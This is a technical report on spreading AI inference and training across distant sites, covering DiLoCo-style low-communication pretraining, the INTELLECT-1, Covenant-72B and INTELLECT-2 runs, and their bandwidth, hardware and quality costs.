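| Deployment | Weights | Chips for prefill | Chips for decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, December 2024 | 671 billion | 32 | 320 |
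| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on H800s, February 2025 | 671 billion | 32 | 144 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H20s, August 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 16 or 32 | 16 or 32 |

So in these deployments the economical unit has not grown with the model, and the number of chips has fallen considerably. The chips account for part of this. An H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and reads about 4 TB from memory in that time, or 74 operations per byte. It reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 tokens per weight, compared with 295 for an H800, so a provider gains less from very large batches. Memory speed still limits decoding at moderate loads. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzed a 671-billion-weight model on 16 H20s with a batch of 64 and found about 11 operations per byte.

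Other deployments vary widely in size. *ExpertPlex* (2026) mentions a deployment of Kimi-K2, another large Chinese model, on 128 H200s. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nvidia recommends 16 of its B200 chips, eight for each stage, but also offers an eight-chip setup. The same model runs on eight H200s with its context limited to 86,016 tokens. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a smaller model with a complete copy on every chip. Separating prefill from decoding on 11 of these chips increased output by only 10.3%.

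Manufacturers have extended their fastest links to many more chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 of them in one rack, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes spreading a model's experts over all 72 for high throughput. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes 384 chips in 16 racks that communicate almost as quickly as chips in one node. These systems make larger units practical, but providers don't need them to serve a very large model at a reasonable cost.

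### Spreading one replica over distant sites

Could a provider avoid even a 16-chip site by spreading a single replica over several cities? With tensor parallelism, it could not do so usefully. Llama 3.1 405B needs two exchanges in each of its 126 layers, so with a round trip of 100 milliseconds the delay is

126 layers × 2 exchanges × 0.1 seconds = 25.2 seconds per token

An answer of 256 tokens, about 190 words, would take nearly two hours. Faster chips or more bandwidth would not help, because all of this time is signal delay.

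Expert parallelism would do somewhat better on delay. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 layers with routed experts, so at one round trip per layer, a token would take at least 5.8 seconds. Bandwidth would also be a problem. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with 400 Gb/s connections and 32 tokens per chip, communication alone would limit each user to 67 tokens a second, or about 15 milliseconds per token. With the links of an NVL72 rack, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second. A 100 Mb/s line is 4,000 times slower than a 400 Gb/s connection, so by the same formula each token would take about a minute.

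Pipeline parallelism tolerates distance much better, because the activations cross a link only once per stage. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) used it to run BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, on consumer graphics cards belonging to different people. Each participant's computer held some of the model's layers and passed its results to the next. The system generated about one token a second, which was slow even then but faster than "offloading", in which one computer repeatedly loads layers from its ordinary memory or disk. The follow-up, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), found that for models above 50 billion weights, sending activations over a slow network can take less time than loading the layers locally. It also added a way to continue an answer when a participant disconnects.

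Suppose a provider splits Llama 3.1 405B into four stages at four sites, with a delay of 50 milliseconds from each to the next. Each of a user's tokens must pass through all four stages before work on the next can begin, so each user gets at most five tokens a second. The stages can work on other users' requests in the meantime, but the links limit the total. Each token's activations take up 33 KB, so a 100 Mb/s line can carry them for only about 380 tokens a second, while the 16 chips in Meta's test processed about 5,000 input tokens a second. An input of 4,096 tokens would need 11 seconds to cross each link. A 10 Gb/s line would remove this bottleneck but not the delay. Pipelining between cities is therefore possible for a provider that accepts slow answers. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) also splits a model over a network, between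 a user's device and a cloud server, to protect the user's data.

Placing prefill and decoding far apart is difficult for a different reason. The prefill chips have to send the key-value cache to the decoding chips. At DeepSeek's speed of 73,700 input tokens a second and 70 KB per token, a prefill node sends about 5 GB a second, over 400 times the capacity of a 100 Mb/s line. DeepSeek-V3's prefill and decoding units should therefore be at the same site. This may change as caches shrink. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, which would reduce the same traffic to about 66 MB a second.

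### What many small sites cost

Dividing a service among many sites leaves each site with fewer requests to batch together. In the H200 measurements, a node with 64 requests produced 40% as many tokens as a node with 512, so each token took 2.5 times as much node time. A busy service can avoid this loss by filling every site, but a service with too few users to do that would do better to keep them on one replica.

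Each site also needs its own copy of the weights, and *ExpertPlex* points out that this takes memory away from the caches. DeepSeek's 144 decoding chips have 11.5 TB of memory, and one copy of the weights uses 6% of it. If the same chips were split across nine sites, with 16 at each, the nine copies would use 52%. The memory left for caches would fall by about half, from 10.8 TB to 5.5 TB, before counting working memory and the extra copies DeepSeek makes of some weights.

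A service split across sites may also lose some of its savings from repeated text. DeepSeek stores the key-value caches of earlier inputs on disk, and on the day it reported, 56.3% of input tokens were already there. Without them, prefill would have required 2.3 times as much computation and the whole service about 54% more nodes. The 54% is an upper limit because most repeats probably come from continued conversations, and the provider can send a returning user to the same site. Openings that many users share take little space, so each site can store its own copy. Sites could also send caches to one another, although 5,000 tokens of DeepSeek-V3's cache would take 28 seconds on a 100 Mb/s line. The main cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for the same number of tokens would take less than half a second.

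Finally, small sites cope less well with random variation in demand. Telephone engineers have long calculated this effect with the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a new arrival finds all servers busy. If there are *n* servers and enough work to keep *a* of them busy on average, then

P(wait) = *W* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ⁻¹/(*n* − 1)! + *W*), where *W* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) × *n*/(*n* − *a*)

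The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, vary in length in a particular way and wait in one queue. At 80% load, a request has a 41% chance of waiting with 10 servers and a 2% chance with 100. The average wait is about 200 times longer with 10 servers. A provider with separate sites of 10 servers would have to run them at about 45% load to bring the chance down to 2%, so it would need nearly 180 servers to do the same work as the pool of 100.

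These numbers exaggerate the problem for language models. A "server" in the formula handles one request at a time, but each of DeepSeek's decoding chips was generating almost 90 answers at once. Even a 16-chip site could handle about 1,400 at once, which is enough to smooth out most random variation. The provider can also pool demand across sites with a load balancer, as Google did for search, because sending a request to another continent adds only a fraction of a second.

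Daily swings in demand are harder to smooth out, because most users in a region are awake at the same time. DeepSeek gave some of its nodes to research and training at night, which a small site used only for inference could not easily do. However, *ExpertPlex* notes that a provider whose units contain hundreds of chips can add or remove capacity only in steps of that size, and that one failed chip can stall an entire unit.

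## INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B: training across sites joined by the internet

Training Llama 3.1 405B over a 100 Mb/s line by the standard method would take about 1,900 years. Developers who train models over the internet therefore use low-communication training, in which each replica trains independently for many steps and the replicas exchange compressed updates only occasionally. In November 2024, Prime Intellect and its partners finished pre-training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. In March 2026, Covenant AI presented Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. Neither model was near the frontier of its time, but the two runs test whether training needs one tightly coupled cluster and what the drawbacks are of training without one.

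### Many local steps, then one exchange

Both runs build on a method from Google DeepMind that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication" training. All replicas start a round with the same weights *w*. Replica *r* then trains on its own share of the text for *H* steps, without contacting the others, and ends up with weights *w*ᵣ. Its accumulated change is

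*d*ᵣ = *w*ᵣ − *w*

The replicas exchange these changes and average them. In the simplest form, the new shared weights are

*w*(next) = *w* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ᵣ + … + *d*_R) / *R*

Every replica adopts the new weights and the next round begins. The formula looks like the one for ordinary training, but each *d*ᵣ sums up *H* steps of work instead of one. Since *d*ᵣ is the same length as a single gradient, the traffic falls by a factor of *H*.

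Plain averaging worked poorly in the DiLoCo experiments, so the method adds momentum, which means each update includes a share of the updates from earlier rounds. This gives more weight to directions in which the replicas keep moving.

In the main experiment, eight replicas of a model with 150 million weights trained for 128 rounds of 500 steps each, starting from a model that had already had some ordinary training. They reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary training with the same computation and a batch eight times larger reached 15.30. A third run did eight times as many steps one after another and reached 14.72, but it took eight times as long. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the replicas trained alone for 1,000 steps per round than when they did so for 50. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million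 weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Compression and overlap

A set of changes to a model's 10 billion weights takes up 40 GB at 32 bits per change, which is a lot for an internet connection even if the replicas send it only every 100 steps. Developers shrink it in two ways. The first is quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. INTELLECT-1's replicas rounded each change to one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits, and added the changes up at full precision so that the rounding errors didn't grow with every addition.

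Sparsification sends only the largest changes. Covenant-72B used a version of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo, which divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Each one needs 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so the compression works out as

64 changes × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

4,096 weights × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

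Each replica stores the part of its changes that it did not send and adds 95% of it to its changes in the next round. This method, called error feedback, lets a small but steady change build up until it is large enough to send. Without it, such heavy compression would lose most of the training signal.

The chips can also keep working during the exchange. In the original DiLoCo, they sit idle while the replicas communicate, and the network is unused for the rest of the round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 successor, *Streaming DiLoCo*, which divides the weights into fragments and sends each one at a different time. A replica sends a fragment, continues training, and receives the averaged version a few steps later. That version is slightly out of date, but a short delay hardly affects the model's quality. Spreading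 out the traffic also lowers the peak data rate, which making the rounds longer does not do on its own.

### INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 used only longer rounds and 8-bit quantization. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) states that the model trained on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days. Thirty contributors supplied the hardware, up to 14 nodes of eight H100s at a time. Connections between nodes carried 500 Mb/s to 4 Gb/s, compared with up to 3,200 Gb/s in a training cluster.

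Each round had 100 local steps and took about 38 minutes. Synchronizing took another seven or eight minutes when the nodes were on three continents, so the chips spent 83% of the time computing. When all the nodes were in the United States, synchronizing took less than two minutes and the chips computed 96% of the time. The replicas exchanged 400 times less data than in ordinary training because they synchronized only once every 100 steps and sent each value in 8 bits instead of the usual 32.

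Training continued as nodes joined and left, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy of the model. The finished model's quality is harder to judge because no one trained the same model on the same text in a single cluster for comparison. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%. Two of Meta's first LLaMA models, also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion weights and 46.9% with 13 billion. INTELLECT-1 scored lower than both on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text.

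### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a much larger run, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, it required

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

This is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only about an eightieth of what Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B.

Anyone with a server of eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part without asking permission and earn rewards through a blockchain. At least 70 participants did so during the run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. To catch cheats, a validator program tested samples of the submitted changes to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It penalized participants whose changes helped no more on the text assigned to them than on other text, a sign that they had copied someone else's work.

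Each round of Covenant-72B's training had 30 local steps in a fixed 20-minute window, followed by an exchange that averaged 70 seconds. The chips therefore computed about 94.5% of the time, more than in INTELLECT-1's global configuration, even though the model was seven times as large and the replicas synchronized more often.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the stated connection speeds, which were at most 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. After compression, one participant's changes are about 2 GB. With 20 participants in a round, each must download the changes of 19 others, or 37 GB, which takes ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. Uploading would take more than two minutes. With transfers this slow, the chips would compute only about 62% of the time. The numbers fit much better if the limits applied to each of a server's eight chips, for a total download speed of 4 Gb/s. That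 would still be 800 times slower than the connections in a training cluster, but faster than most households or small offices have.

With this way of exchanging changes, each participant also has to download more as the network grows. With 1,000 participants, each would download 2 TB per round, so an intermediate computer would have to combine the changes first.

To compare Covenant-72B with ordinary training, Lidin and colleagues also tested two models trained on single clusters, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. K2 is the closer match because it took only about 15% more computation than Covenant-72B, while Llama 2 70B was trained on nearly twice as many tokens as Covenant-72B.

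| Test (percent correct) | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion weights) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
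| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and loses on four, mostly by small margins. The models were trained on different text, and better text could have offset losses from the training method. A large loss of quality therefore seems unlikely from these results, but a moderate one remains possible. Both comparison models were well behind the frontier by 2026.

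### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

Google has been working on low-communication training to keep failed or slow hardware from holding up a whole run. A single failed chip can stop a whole cluster, as in Meta's training run, and the original DiLoCo still makes every replica wait for the slowest at the end of a round. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the replicas send their changes to a central program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. The weights are split into 24 fragments, and at each step the program updates one fragment with the changes from whichever replicas are ready. A replica that breaks down misses a few updates and catches up later.

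Google's researchers simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year. Ordinary training, even with software that lets it continue on fewer chips, did useful work 58% of the time. Training split across eight decoupled replicas did useful work 88% of the time. Tight coupling therefore wastes computing time in very large clusters, and a company may want to loosen it even when all its chips are in one building.

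The same design works over long distances. Google trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight replicas in four regions of the United States, using only the bandwidth available at the time. Training ran at about the same speed as when all the replicas were in one data center. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than ten times slower, although the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived because no company would attempt such a run without reserving bandwidth. They also calculated the bandwidth needed to train a model with 5 billion weights across two data centers while keeping the chips busy 90% of the time. With one-second steps, ordinary training needs 104 Gb/s and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 1.7 Gb/s, or 0.43 Gb/s with 4-bit changes. Going from 16 bits to 4 increased the loss (the error in predicting text) by only 0.09%. Going to 2 bits increased it by 32%, so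 SparseLoCo seems to need the rest of its scheme to make 2-bit values work.

Google's tests compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary training on the same model and data, which the tests of Covenant-72B did not. A model with 9 billion weights averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo, and 67.8 and 56.2 when trained the ordinary way. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* cites a 2025 experiment by Acker and colleagues in which their version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training, and attributes the difference from Google's results to how well each team had made the method work.

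### Why averaging costs quality

After 30 or 500 steps alone, the replicas have become different models, and their average may be worse than any of them. Suppose a model has two weights and predicts perfectly whenever their product is 1. If one replica reaches weights of 2 and 0.5 and another reaches 0.5 and 2, both predict perfectly, but their average has weights of 1.25 and 1.25, with a product of about 1.56.

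Part of the work also cancels out. Google's researchers found that the changes from different replicas were nearly at right angles to one another, except in the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. When *R* changes of equal length are at right angles, their average is shorter by a factor of √*R*, so it has 35% of their length with eight replicas and would have 1% with 10,000. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and combines the results. In a test with 16 replicas of a small model, this raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. The method restores the length of the step, but each replica still has only a small influence on the direction.

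*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured how DiLoCo changes the loss when the total amount of text and computation stays constant. With eight replicas and 30 local steps, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two replicas, the largest models did slightly better than with ordinary training. DiLoCo with a single replica also did better, even though nothing is distributed, so some of the method's good results come from its use of momentum. A fair estimate of how distribution affects the loss should therefore use DiLoCo with one replica as the baseline.

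Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does this, and estimates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in computation. Interpolating between the model sizes in the results of Charles and colleagues gives a factor of about 1.9 for 90 million weights and 1.4 for 2.4 billion, so 1.5 is a reasonable middle value that may be too high for large models. Epoch AI then extrapolates to 10,000 replicas, which it says would need six times as much computation as a centralized run. The figure follows if every eightfold increase in replicas costs another factor of 1.5:

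log 10,000 ÷ log 8 ≈ 4.4

1.5^4.4 ≈ 6

Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate. The experiments behind it used at most eight replicas, and nobody knows whether the penalty would keep growing at the same rate with 1,000 times as many.

### Large data centers on dedicated fiber

A company that owns several large data centers can avoid the loss of quality by connecting them with fiber fast enough for ordinary training, like the 4,800 km network described earlier. Epoch AI designed that network to see whether one company could train on 10 GW of power without finding it all in one place. Its 23 sites would be next to existing gas power plants with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity each.

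Google has already divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 km apart. But Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power for them, because using several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and adds more links that can fail.

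To an inspector, such a network would look little like Covenant-72B. Even the smallest of the 23 sites would hold about 110,000 chips and draw as much power as a small city, and a single owner would have to lay fiber between all of them. But Decoupled DiLoCo could make the fiber less conspicuous. If the sites exchanged one of 24 fragments per step at 4 bits per weight and spread the transfer over the full five-second step, each link would need about 2,400 Gb/s instead of 6 million Gb/s. A single pair of fibers can carry about twenty times that. No one has tried the method near this scale, but it could let large sites train together without an unusual connection.

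### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet was probably feasible at frontier scale, because developers had not yet combined all the available techniques. Adding 4-bit values and sparsification to INTELLECT-1's methods would allow a model eight times as large and a run with 64 times as much computation. Overlapping communication with computation could multiply the amount of computation by another four. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a thirtieth of what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of. Reaching the frontier would therefore also require faster connections or more compression.

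Data parallelism also limits model size, because every participant needs enough memory for a full replica. Pluralis Research has instead split a model with 8 billion weights into pipeline stages on different machines and compressed the activations sent between them by a factor of up to 100. Splitting a model this way becomes easier as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the activations but quadruples the computation. Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute, as *INTELLECT-2* (2025) demonstrated, because most of it is inference.

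Epoch AI saw computing capacity as the bigger obstacle. The largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest centralized ones. Since 2020, the computation used in internet runs had grown by a factor of 20 a year, compared with 5 for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that the trends would last. One precedent it looked at was Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins and at its peak could have supported a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI based a much higher ceiling, about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, on the Bitcoin network, which had equipment worth about $30 billion. It thought decentralized networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger in the coming years but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

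Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026 as the largest such run, has not narrowed the gap with the frontier. It used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and frontier runs have presumably grown since. The run was eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, which had finished 16 months earlier, so growth was just under 5 times a year. That is about the same as at the frontier and far below 20 times a year. Two runs are not enough to establish a trend, but on this evidence decentralized training is at best growing as fast as the frontier. The network behind Covenant-72B may also have been slower than Epoch AI believed. Epoch AI put its speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 1/300 of the largest data centers, but the batch size and round length that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8 × 10¹⁶ with all 20 participants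 at work.

This forecast is about volunteers and small companies that would have to collect chips from many owners. A government or large company that already has the chips would face only the technical costs. If Meta had put each of its 128 replicas of Llama 3.1 405B at a different site, with 128 H100s at each, the run would have needed about 2.6 times as much computation, by Epoch AI's extrapolation. The 67 days of training would have become about 170, plus the time lost to synchronization. Competitive developers will therefore continue to build large clusters as long as they are free to. But tight coupling is not physically required, even though it makes training much more efficient, and a developer with something to hide might accept a delay of a few months to stay below a registration threshold.

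## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning that is mostly inference

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were pretraining runs, in which a model learns by predicting existing text. Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and producing one is inference. A developer can therefore produce rollouts at unconnected sites, much as a provider spreads a public inference service across them. Prime Intellect did so in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights.

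### The loop

Each step of the loop starts with the generators, machines that hold a copy of the model and produce rollouts. In *INTELLECT-2*, they wrote 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics or programming problems, for a total of 4,096 rollouts per step. A program scored each answer 1 or 0 by comparing it with the known solution or running tests on the code. The trainer, a separate group of chips, used the scores to update the weights, then sent the new weights to the generators for the next round.

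The trainer updates the model by comparing scores within each group of 16 answers. In the simplest version of the method, it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

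Request-level parallelism applies to the rollouts because no generator needs another's output. The trainer compares the 16 answers to a problem only after the generators have finished them, so each answer could come from a different country. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) calls inference "embarrassingly parallel and communication-free." The first term is programmers' slang for work that takes no effort to divide. The generators ran vLLM, an inference program that many public services also use.

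Epoch AI puts the number of contributing nodes at over 800. According to the launch post for *INTELLECT-2*, a machine with four RTX 3090s, gaming graphics cards from 2020, was enough to take part. The four cards have 96 GB of memory in total, which leaves some room for caches after the 64 GB of weights.

### Working with old weights

In the strict form of reinforcement learning, the generators wait for new weights before they write anything else, and the trainer waits for their rollouts. INTELLECT-2 was asynchronous, which means that both sides kept working. The generators used weights that were two steps out of date. If *w*ₜ stands for the trainer's weights at step *t*, then

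*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + (update computed from rollouts that *w*ₜ₋₂ produced)

The lag of two steps follows from the timing. Sending new weights to all the generators took 14 minutes on average. The trainer had a full batch of rollouts 22 minutes later in the run with shorter answers and 29 minutes later in the run with longer answers, for a total of 36 to 43 minutes. Each training step took 21 or 22 minutes, so the trainer completed about two steps in that time. Because the transfers happened while the trainer and generators were computing, the trainer's chips were rarely idle.

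Old weights do little harm because a correct solution is still correct if an earlier version of the model wrote it. Before the main runs, Prime Intellect tested lags of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and its scores rose just as they did without a lag. The trainer treated old rollouts as if the current weights had produced them. But the test used a small model and short texts, and some kinds of training are more sensitive to lag. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that distillation, in which a model learns from another model's guidance on its own answers, often needs answers from the current weights.

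Low-communication pretraining also lets sites work with outdated information, but each replica updates its own weights, and averaging them lowers quality somewhat. In INTELLECT-2, only the trainer updated the weights, so the generators' copies, even when outdated, never diverged into separate models that needed merging.

### Rollouts out, weights in

A rollout is text, so it takes up very little space. At roughly two bytes per token, a rollout of 10,000 tokens comes to

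10,000 tokens × 2 bytes = 20 KB

4,096 rollouts × 20 KB = 82 MB

A 100 Mb/s line could carry all the rollouts for a training step in less than seven seconds. Strangers operated INTELLECT-2's generators, so each generator also had to send proof that it had used the right model. The proof consisted of compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations. A validator recomputed some of these by reading the finished text in one pass, which can be up to 100 times faster than writing it. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, an account of a later project, reports that these proofs take about 8 bytes per token. They would raise the total to about 410 MB, which would take 33 seconds to send on the same line. A company that used only its own machines could leave the proofs out.

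The weights are far larger:

32 billion weights × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 64 GB

64 GB ÷ 12.5 MB per second ≈ 85 minutes

At 16 bits, the model's gradients would be as large as its weights file, but replicas in ordinary training have to combine their gradients at every step, whereas a generator only downloads a finished file. If the file arrives damaged, the generator discards it and waits for the next version while the other generators keep working. Prime Intellect distributed the weights through relay servers, as a video service does with films, so the trainer did not have to send a separate copy to every generator.

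Even so, a 100 Mb/s line would have been too slow for INTELLECT-2 as Prime Intellect ran it. After the 85-minute download, the weights would have been about four training steps old, and they would have been older still by the time the rollouts reached the trainer. The actual transfers averaged about 590 Mb/s. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes the same bottleneck with a smaller model, whose 8 billion weights took more than 100 seconds to send over ordinary connections, far longer than generating the rollouts.

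A rollout can involve much more than 20 KB of data when the model works as an agent, using tools over many turns. *RollArt* (2025) reports that each exchange between an agent and its environment carries between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes, and that one rollout can involve hundreds or thousands of exchanges. With 1,000 exchanges of 100 KB each, a rollout would generate 100 MB of traffic. All of it can stay on site if the tools run next to the model. If they run elsewhere, 1,000 round trips of 50 milliseconds each add 50 seconds to the rollout.

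### Sending only what changed

Developers have since found a way to shrink the weight updates without losing any information. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights that the generators use stay exactly the same from one step to the next. The reason is rounding. The usual 16-bit format stores a weight to only two or three significant digits, so an adjustment smaller than about 1/256 of the weight usually disappears. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is

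0.01 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.00004

A typical adjustment in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, which is 13 times too small to change a weight's rounded value. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small adjustments accumulate until they change the rounded value. The generators need to download only the values that have changed, and they end up with exactly the same weights as if they had downloaded the whole file.

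Miahi and Belilovsky tested this over the public internet with a model of about 7 billion weights. The average update was 108 MB instead of 14 GB, or about 130 times smaller. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports reductions of up to about 100 times. If INTELLECT-2's updates shrank by a factor of 130, each would be about 0.5 GB and take 39 seconds to send over a 100 Mb/s line instead of 85 minutes.

The method also seems to work for much larger models. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo-DCR*, found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of the weights changed per step in six openly available models. Copying all the weights of a trillion-weight model between two of Amazon's cloud regions took 87.5 minutes. For models with 30 billion to a trillion weights, their system was 12 to 40 times faster than copying everything, in tests that assumed 3% or 5% of the weights had changed. These savings depend on reinforcement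 learning's adjustments being so small that most disappear in rounding. Pretraining adjustments are 100 to 1,000 times larger, so rounding would erase far fewer of them.

### The trainer still needs fast links

INTELLECT-2's trainer was a conventional cluster. It split the weights, gradients and other training data across its chips, which had to exchange them during every update. Like any inference site, each generator also needed fast links if it ran one replica across several chips. Only the connections between generators, and between generators and the trainer, could be slow.

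Developers could also try to spread the trainer over several sites. This is harder, because the trainers' gradients contain changes to nearly every weight. For a model with 32 billion weights, a set of 32-bit gradients takes up 128 GB. Miahi and Belilovsky adapted DiLoCo so that four trainers ran separately for four or eight steps and then exchanged only the changes large enough not to be lost in rounding. The models did as well on mathematics problems as with ordinary DiLoCo. For the largest, with about 7 billion weights, each exchange fell from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB per trainer. They calculate that a trainer that computes for 50 seconds between exchanges would need 2.6 Gb/s to keep its chips busy 90% of the time, while sending weights to a generator would need only 0.2 Gb/s. They ran the four trainers on chips with fast links between them, so the method has not been tested over a slow network.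 The rounds are also much shorter than the 500 steps DiLoCo uses in pretraining, and one of the models became unstable when its trainers ran separately for more than four steps.

### Four times as much generation as training

Prime Intellect estimates that INTELLECT-2 used 4 to 4.5 times as much computation generating rollouts as training on them, so training accounted for about a fifth of the total.

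The trainer used a small share of the generated tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass for generating a rollout and the usual three times as much arithmetic for training on it. If the trainer used every rollout once, generation would need a third as much arithmetic as training. Taken literally, a four-to-one ratio of generation to training arithmetic means that the generators wrote about twelve tokens for each one the trainer used.

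Filtering explains at least part of this. The trainer discarded every group of answers with identical scores, so the generators kept producing answers until the trainer had a full batch of useful groups. Prime Intellect expects the ratio to rise as models attempt harder problems, because they will fail more often for each success. Templar Research also reports generating three to four times as many rollouts as its trainer could use, which let it select the most informative ones.

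Generation takes up an even larger share of chip time than of arithmetic because memory speed limits decoding. Jiang and colleagues say rollouts take up over 70% of the total running time. They add that developers can generate rollouts in other data centers or on customer-serving chips that would otherwise be idle.

### What the model gained

Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further over two weeks. The improvement was small.

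| Test (score in percent) | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain of 2.2 points on the 2024 test amounts to less than one problem. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the aims. Prime Intellect says there was little to gain because Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning. Scores on the training problems did rise significantly. The run is good evidence that the loop works over the internet, but it is a weak basis for estimating how much a model can gain from such training.

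Later results are more encouraging, though they come from smaller models. Templar Research's grail project began with a model of 1.5 billion weights. Its trainer stayed in one place while other people's machines generated rollouts in windows of about six minutes. One machine with a single chip and the standard software produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the most productive participant produced more than 7,000. Miahi and Belilovsky's internet test used the same network with a model of about 7 billion weights, a single Nvidia B200 chip as the trainer and connections of about 400 Mb/s. The model's score rose by 50.1 percentage points on mathematics problems, and a related model gained 49.4 points on programming tasks.

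INTELLECT-2 was still the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run as of December 2025, according to Epoch AI. Prime Intellect trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting but still used asynchronous reinforcement learning, so the method is useful even to developers who have a cluster.

### How much of frontier training this covers

Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model to start from, and developers normally pretrain large models in clusters. How much INTELLECT-2's example matters therefore depends on how much of a developer's computation comes after pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, write that the leading AI companies are concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning. But few companies publish figures, and Epoch AI calls the data on this scaling thin.

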